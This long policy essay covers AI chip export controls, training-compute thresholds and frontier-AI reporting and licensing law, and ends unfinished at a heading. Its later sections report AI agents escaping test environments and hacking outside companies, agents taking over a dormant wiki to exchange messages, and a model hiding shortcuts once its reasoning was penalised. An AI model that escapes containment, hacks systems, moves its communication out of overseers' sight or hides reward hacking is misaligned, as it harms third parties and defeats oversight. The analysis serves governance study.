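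Export controls account for only part of the gap in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They would therefore probably own fewer chips even in an open market. Still, the evidence supports the claim that a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers, by months rather than years.

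### Whether American developers use the time

Several people who could use the American lead to improve safety now say they want to. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators.

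Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its terms: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these terms limits how fast a company may advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the industry was in effect told to press ahead and police itself.

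A lead can become a reason not to slow down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has argued that because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she infers from current policy that the implicit answer is always a larger lead. If she is right, controls could keep widening the lead without anyone ever using it for safety.

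Slowing down might shrink the American lead less than Sacks fears. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they copy proven methods, buy older training data cheaply and distill American models. If American companies released their models six months later, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own and stay ahead. However, American companies are also trying to stop distillation. If they succeed, China will fall further behind, but its progress will depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay will reduce the lead by closer to a full month.

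The greater obstacle is competition at home, which export controls do not address. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic the most pivotal race in AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic, which he considers the current leader, is preparing to sell shares to the public, so its investors have a financial interest in how fast it moves. Amodei (2026) partly accepts the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing in November that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

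In the race model, a domestic rival can cancel the benefit of a lead over China. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity but mention different levels as a possible refinement. With that change, the leader's safety s can't exceed Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, for any rival, so the lowest of these limits applies. In the table below, the leader is 0.1 ahead of an American rival whose enmity is 0.2, which limits its safety to 0.5. The Chinese rival's enmity is 0.8.

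| Lead over the Chinese rival | Safety limit due to the Chinese rival | Safety limit due to the American rival | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% |

Export controls help as long as the leading American developer's closest rival is Chinese. Once its closest rival is another American developer, a longer lead over China makes nobody safer, because that rival would overtake the leader if it took more care. The numbers behind this argument are invented, and nobody can measure the enmity between rivals, but if Second Thoughts is right about which race matters most, the United States may already be near the point where export controls stop helping.

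American companies could agree to slow down, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, days after the other chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege that the chief executives' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

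### How China responds

China's most visible response has been to replace American chips. Data centers that choose Chinese processors over Nvidia's can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water, Világgazdaság reports. Regulators have told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters sources cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* explains that Huawei makes up for its weaker individual chips by linking many of them into large systems.

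If this effort succeeds, the United States will lose its influence over China's compute. How much that matters depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s, but concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI's decisive acceleration comes only in the 2030s. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei expects the critical period to come within the next several years. A longer lead now is worth the loss of influence in the 2030s for someone who shares that forecast, but it may not be for someone who expects slower progress.

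Controls may also make a trailing rival more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' unsafe choices reflected early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. But the experiment kept the competitive structure the same, so it can't show whether a much wider gap would make the trailing player more reckless or lead it to stop racing.

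The effect on hostility between the United States and China is harder to measure. China's leadership called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports, and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if its rival gained an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI than about being the first to build a general intelligence. If Chan is right, American policy could intensify a contest that Beijing doesn't yet treat as all-important.

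Some cooperation has survived the export controls. In September, while most chip controls remained in force, the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That doesn't prove the controls don't hurt cooperation, since Washington had relaxed its policy on H200 sales earlier in the year.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses another race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to criticise Amodei's plan. In one of the model's possible outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. This danger ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply falls. The commentary therefore faults Amodei for devoting three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The criticism is fair about motives, but a follower with few chips may be unable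 to sprint however much it wants to.

### Why an agreement needs more than denial

Export controls work even if a rival refuses to cooperate. An agreement to slow down requires each side to be able to check the other's restraint, which controls don't make possible. They limit how many chips China has, but they don't reveal how China uses them or show China what American laboratories are doing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, supports extending the American lead but lists technology for verifying agreements between distrustful parties as a separate task.

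Fist and colleagues also hope that a longer lead will strengthen the American position in negotiations. It could, if the United States were willing to relax its controls in return for limits on both sides. But Amodei wants to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls", and the AI Overwatch Act would put some of the controls into law. A government that has ruled out relaxing its controls can't offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint.

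## Training-compute thresholds: where the legal line falls and what it catches

A training-compute threshold is the number of operations above which training a model brings legal duties for its developer, such as testing the model and reporting to a regulator. It is meant to identify the few models that officials should examine closely. Unlike export controls, it doesn't restrict who can buy chips.

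In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute suits legal thresholds because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A company planning a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP knows that it will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 but not the American thresholds of 10^26. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips in 2024 cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run.

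They concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater potential for harm, but none of these links is exact. They therefore want the line to trigger scrutiny, and they want tests of the model's abilities to determine which safeguards it needs. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also treat the line as a filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. A filter can catch some harmless models without much damage, because their developers only face extra checks. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may examine it.

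### The lines in law and in proposals

| Rule | Line | Company-size test | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue test similar to California's | State legislature |
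| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Commerce Department, up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Commerce Department, up only |

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating artificial training data. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

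The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as a way to update it without full parliamentary approval. It can also classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, based on benchmarks and other indicators. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the example of a developer that uses less than 10^25 FLOP to distill a large model into a smaller one that is nearly as capable.

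Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so most of these companies fall far below the threshold.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Under SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. A company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's large model doesn't become a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself used or intends to use. Starting in 2027, the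 state's Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, a case that California's definition doesn't mention. When the governor signed the bill in December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

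The 2023 executive order set its lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal statute has replaced it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would restore a federal threshold of 10^26. A Commerce Department official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, and could raise it but not lower it.

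That restriction is hard to justify, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the line. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms improve enough to have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, abilities that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European line. Heim and Koessler also mention reasons to raise a line, such as if evidence shows that the models it catches are harmless, or if cheaper chips bring smaller companies within its scope. The Commission can weigh both sets of reasons, but lowering the FRONTIER Act's line would take a new act of Congress.

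### How many models the lines catch

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Independent counts rely mostly on Epoch AI. Its list of publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from twelve developers but stops in mid-2025. Only two entries have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Eight entries have no numerical estimate.

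Only projections exist for the present and future. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the 2017–2023 pattern. The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% ranges, for the total number of models released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
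|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar figure, about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its low and high scenarios give about 10 and 80. It projects more than 200 by 2030.

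Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those years, so the match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than a test on other years would be. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller models and any that developers keep secret. Training runs larger than Grok 4's, the largest known, may also exist, because many developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate how much compute they used.

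A fixed threshold catches more models each year because leading developers keep training larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold. If Kumar and Manning are right, the number of models above the threshold will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and regulators will need more staff, lighter duties or a higher threshold.

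A threshold could instead move with the largest model to date. One forecast puts about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, with no clear upward trend through 2028. A moving threshold would keep regulators' workload steady, but it would release older models from scrutiny even if they were no safer.

### Hooker's critique

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to track. Better data, distillation and fine-tuning allow smaller models to do what only larger ones could do before. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters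 rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hooker often compares models by number of parameters. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show how much less compute the newer models needed. But Heim and Koessler accept the general point that algorithmic progress gradually weakens the link between a given threshold and a given level of risk.

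Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so any choice is partly a guess. Pistillo and colleagues cite the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, when the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The biological line of 10^23 shows how a guess can go wrong. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six, yet Hooker saw no sign that such models were markedly more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid this line by keeping biological data below half of the total.

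People can also disagree about how to count operations. Some models send each input to a few specialised parts, called experts, and Hooker asks whether the total should include all the experts or only those active at a given moment. It is also unclear how to treat several models that work together, or a model that passes from one developer to another between stages of training. Heim and Koessler consider such details unimportant when training compute grows fourfold a year, since even a twofold difference in the count equals only six months' growth. That is true for the largest developers, but developers near the threshold have a reason to choose whichever method puts them below it.

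Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the compute used in pre-training, the initial large run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. Developers have since begun to use much more compute on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, so California's decision to count later training as well now looks sounder.

In reply to critics, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is compatible with Hooker's evidence, because new abilities tend to appear first in very large models and smaller ones catch up later. A compute threshold is therefore good at identifying the first model with a dangerous ability, but it often misses the smaller models that follow.

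Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get leading companies talking to the government, but expects them to fail as a basis for rules that impose real costs on developers. Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to the models released, and combining it with other measures in a risk index.

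### What else could trigger the duties

Tests of a model's abilities would measure the danger more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. They can also miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning or better prompting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects them as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk an advanced system might pose. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms. It should track abilities better than raw compute but is much harder to measure.

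Revenue is easy to check and shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to what they are building. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it had anything to sell. However much it spent, it would escape SB 53's heavier duties, and it wouldn't count as a "large frontier developer" under the FRONTIER Act until its revenue over three years passed $50 million. A spending test with no revenue requirement would catch it. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken that test much if laboratories spent the savings on more training.

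Regulators could also count chips. The 2023 order required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. Such a rule can reveal a site before anyone starts a dangerous run there, but it also catches sites that only run trained models for users. Developers can stay below the threshold by using fewer chips for longer. At a third of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would complete a 10^26-operation run in about five weeks, while 10,000 would need less than six months.

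These alternatives work better as additions to a compute threshold than as replacements, because none is both available as early as compute and as closely related to a model's abilities. European and Californian law already uses some of them as additions.

### What the lines do against each danger

Thresholds are most useful against an uncontrolled training run at a known laboratory. The leading developers train models so far above the thresholds that measurement errors hardly matter. Epoch AI found that its compute estimates based on benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model near 10^25 on the wrong side of the threshold, but not one at fifty times that level. SB 53 also helps by treating a company as a frontier developer once it starts training, rather than when it releases the model. The AI Act applies to companies that place models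 on the European market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's reach over models that developers use only internally is less clear.

The developer of a hidden project would not report it. A threshold would make that failure to report illegal if the developer were subject to the law, but someone would still have to find the site.

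Against misuse, thresholds can help only indirectly, by making large developers test the models that criminals might later use. The criminals themselves don't need to exceed a threshold. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 1% of its original compute takes 10^23 FLOP, which 64 H100s at a third of peak speed could supply in about four weeks. Specialised models can be dangerous with even less compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers switched from avoiding toxic molecules to seeking them. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. The European and Californian thresholds cover only general-purpose models, so a tool like this would fall outside them however much compute it used.

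A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes well. Regulators can raise it as training runs grow and still monitor the most advanced laboratories, but to limit misuse they would have to lower it as algorithms improve, until it covered hundreds or thousands of mostly harmless models.

Thresholds do little to slow a race, because none of these laws caps the size of a training run. A developer that crosses 10^26 can go on to 10^27 under the same duties. Only the duties could delay developers, and they don't apply to all of them equally. A Chinese laboratory that sells only at home is outside European and American rules, and a new American company may be exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue grows.

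## What reporting and licensing achieve at known frontier laboratories

A training-compute threshold identifies a developer, but its effect depends on what the developer must then do. Suppose a laboratory is open and obeys the law, but its managers are in a hurry and its safeguards are poor. The law could require it to notify the authorities of a training run, report test results and incidents, get permission for the run, or stop when ordered. Notices and reports give officials information, but only a permit requirement or a stop order can prevent a reckless run. European and American law has very little of either.

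| Duty | European and American law | Main proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a run | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, which would register developers but not individual runs |
| Report tests and incidents | EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | FRONTIER Act |
| Obtain permission | None known | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, before release only |
| Obey a stop order | Limited European powers over models on the market | FRONTIER Act |

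### Duties already in force

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Laboratories plan large runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training starts. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its officials may now request technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office, the department responsible, is adding 38 people and has opened a whistleblower tool. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue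 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), understates these powers when he says the AI Office can't keep a model off the European market and can do nothing stronger than impose fines. But the Article 93 measures concern models on the market, and the Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run.

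California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires a permit to train a model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists the main state AI laws and mentions none that licenses training by compute. New York's governor has suspended data-center permits for a year (Faegre Drinker, 2026), but laboratories can still train in existing data centers or in other states.

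The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. In May, companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities rather than on compute. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance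 or permits.

Google put its Gemini 4 Argon model through the voluntary review process, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Such a review begins after the model has been trained, so it may change how a company releases the model but can't affect how the company trained it.

The US government has cut off access to models without a licensing law. In June, after concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used an export-control directive to make the company suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. According to Slaughter and May, more than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos two weeks later, and the government lifted most of the restrictions four days after that. The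 directive didn't stop Anthropic from training new models.

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would set three tiers of requirements. Any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model by its release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, that reports on them at least every six months.

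The newsletter Policy Gradients points out that the yearly auditor would check only whether a developer follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether its safety practices are good enough. So a large developer with a weak framework could pass its audit. The verifier's standard is also loose, because the bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expects enormous benefits could therefore accept a considerable chance of disaster.

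One clause would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The fine for not having a statement on file is $10,000 a day.

The bill's stop order is stronger, as it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order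 would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

No other federal authority could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit would protect developers from improvised orders, but it might also prevent officials from repeating the June directive if they justified it by an imminent catastrophe.

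The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, comes closer to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to submit it to the Energy Department for testing and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not release its model, even as open source, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban applies to release, so a laboratory could still finish the training run and use the model internally.

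Other bills go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to oversee it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by November, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January.

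### A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

To see what officials could learn from these duties, suppose a laboratory plans to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the largest known run used, and assigns 100,000 H100s to it. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would finish in 88 days. Pre-training uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP and takes 70 days, and reinforcement learning uses the other 10^26 and takes 18. In practice, reinforcement learning would probably take longer because it tends to use chips less efficiently. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the whole run would cost about $350 million, or $4 million a day.

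While a company is planning a training run, European officials can learn from its notice who owns the run, how large it will be and when it will start. They can check the size against the number of chips and the schedule. American officials would learn less, because the FRONTIER Act's yearly registration wouldn't include the run, although the revoked 2023 executive order had required companies to report planned training. A company new to this scale could finish its run before it had to register, because the bill gives it 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer.

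The notice also leaves out most of the work that leads up to the run, including the smaller experiments in which laboratories test new training methods. If OpenAI divided its research compute in 2025 as it had in 2024, Epoch AI's figures imply that experiments used more than a quarter of all its compute and final runs less than a quarter. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, together using as much compute as the hypothetical run, without any of them crossing even the European threshold.

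Pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP on the second day and 10^26 on the eighteenth. Progress reports at this stage could confirm that the laboratory is keeping the run to its declared size, and an unexpected increase would give officials a reason to ask questions. Officials can't tell from the compute total whether the model is learning to design a pathogen or break into a computer network, so they would also need tests of unfinished versions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would summarise its internal risks every three months, so the whole 88-day run could fit between two summaries.

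In reinforcement learning, what the laboratory rewards and penalises strongly influences the model's behaviour but hardly affects the number of operations. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A compute report would have looked the same with or without the mistake, and an inspector who read the model's reasoning might have concluded that its behaviour had improved.

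Google's safety report on the model, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors so that the model's written reasoning stays useful for spotting bad behaviour. A regulator could ask every developer whether it does the same, but would need access to the training setup to check the answer. Regulators also cannot assume that laboratories monitor their own training. In October the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests of its oversight began.

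Once training ends, the laboratory's own staff may use the model for weeks or months before anyone outside sees it. By then the compute report is complete, and it doesn't cover the model's access to the internet, passwords or the company's code. This internal use also needs little computing power. If 500 copies of a 400-billion-parameter model worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and each processed a million tokens, they would use about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in training.

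### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. Faegre Drinker reports that the models found unknown software flaws and used them, along with stolen passwords, to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that several hundred agents were involved.

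Anthropic then admitted that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured what was meant to be a simulated environment, giving Claude real internet access. Google may have had a similar problem. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models escaped a test environment and hacked three companies.

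Government testers have had the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Some agents carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Official supervision of a test therefore doesn't guarantee containment, though it did mean that a public body saw and published the results.

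Incident reports are much better suited to such events than compute reports, if the law defines an incident broadly enough. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so an escape like OpenAI's would probably be reportable within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. The AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would allow seven days.

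### Whether European law reaches a model in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a laboratory test and attacks real systems. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

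The Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with its plans cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That argument is reasonable because, as KultureGeek notes, Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. But Article 55 binds a developer only if the Act covers its model, so it doesn't settle the case of a model that the developer never intends to release. If the laboratory in the example kept its model for internal use, it might not even have to notify the Commission of the run.

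The case has moved slowly. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission sent formal questions in October and received the answers on 24 November. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings in December or January, five months or more after the incidents. The hypothetical laboratory could start and finish its run in that time. An investigation this slow can't stop a run in progress, though the threat of a fine may make companies more careful about the next one.

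Officials also depend on what companies tell them. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that legislators learned of an escape "from a corporate blog", The Next Web reports. OpenAI has since filed an official report on a separate incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay.

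### What a stop order could do

An American emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could work faster. It could impose a 45-day suspension, half as long as the hypothetical run, starting the day the developer received the order. The maximum daily fine would be two and a half times the run's daily cost, so few companies would ignore the order to save time.

Officials would struggle to know when to issue a stop order, because they would have little evidence of an imminent catastrophe during pre-training. Their best source would be the licensed verifiers, who would have access to a developer's records, staff and systems and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. But only the top tier of developers must hire a verifier. For other laboratories, the evidence would probably come from an incident. A stop order could keep a known problem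 from getting worse, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked a run that has caused no visible trouble.

A licence would require the developer to show that its precautions were adequate before it went ahead. At the planning stage, officials could judge the laboratory's security and its plans for monitoring training, but they would have no model to test. They could instead require separate permission before reinforcement learning and before internal use, when there would be a model to test. That would address the problems at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic more directly than a single decision based on the size of the run, but none of the main bills does this.

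### The costs of licensing

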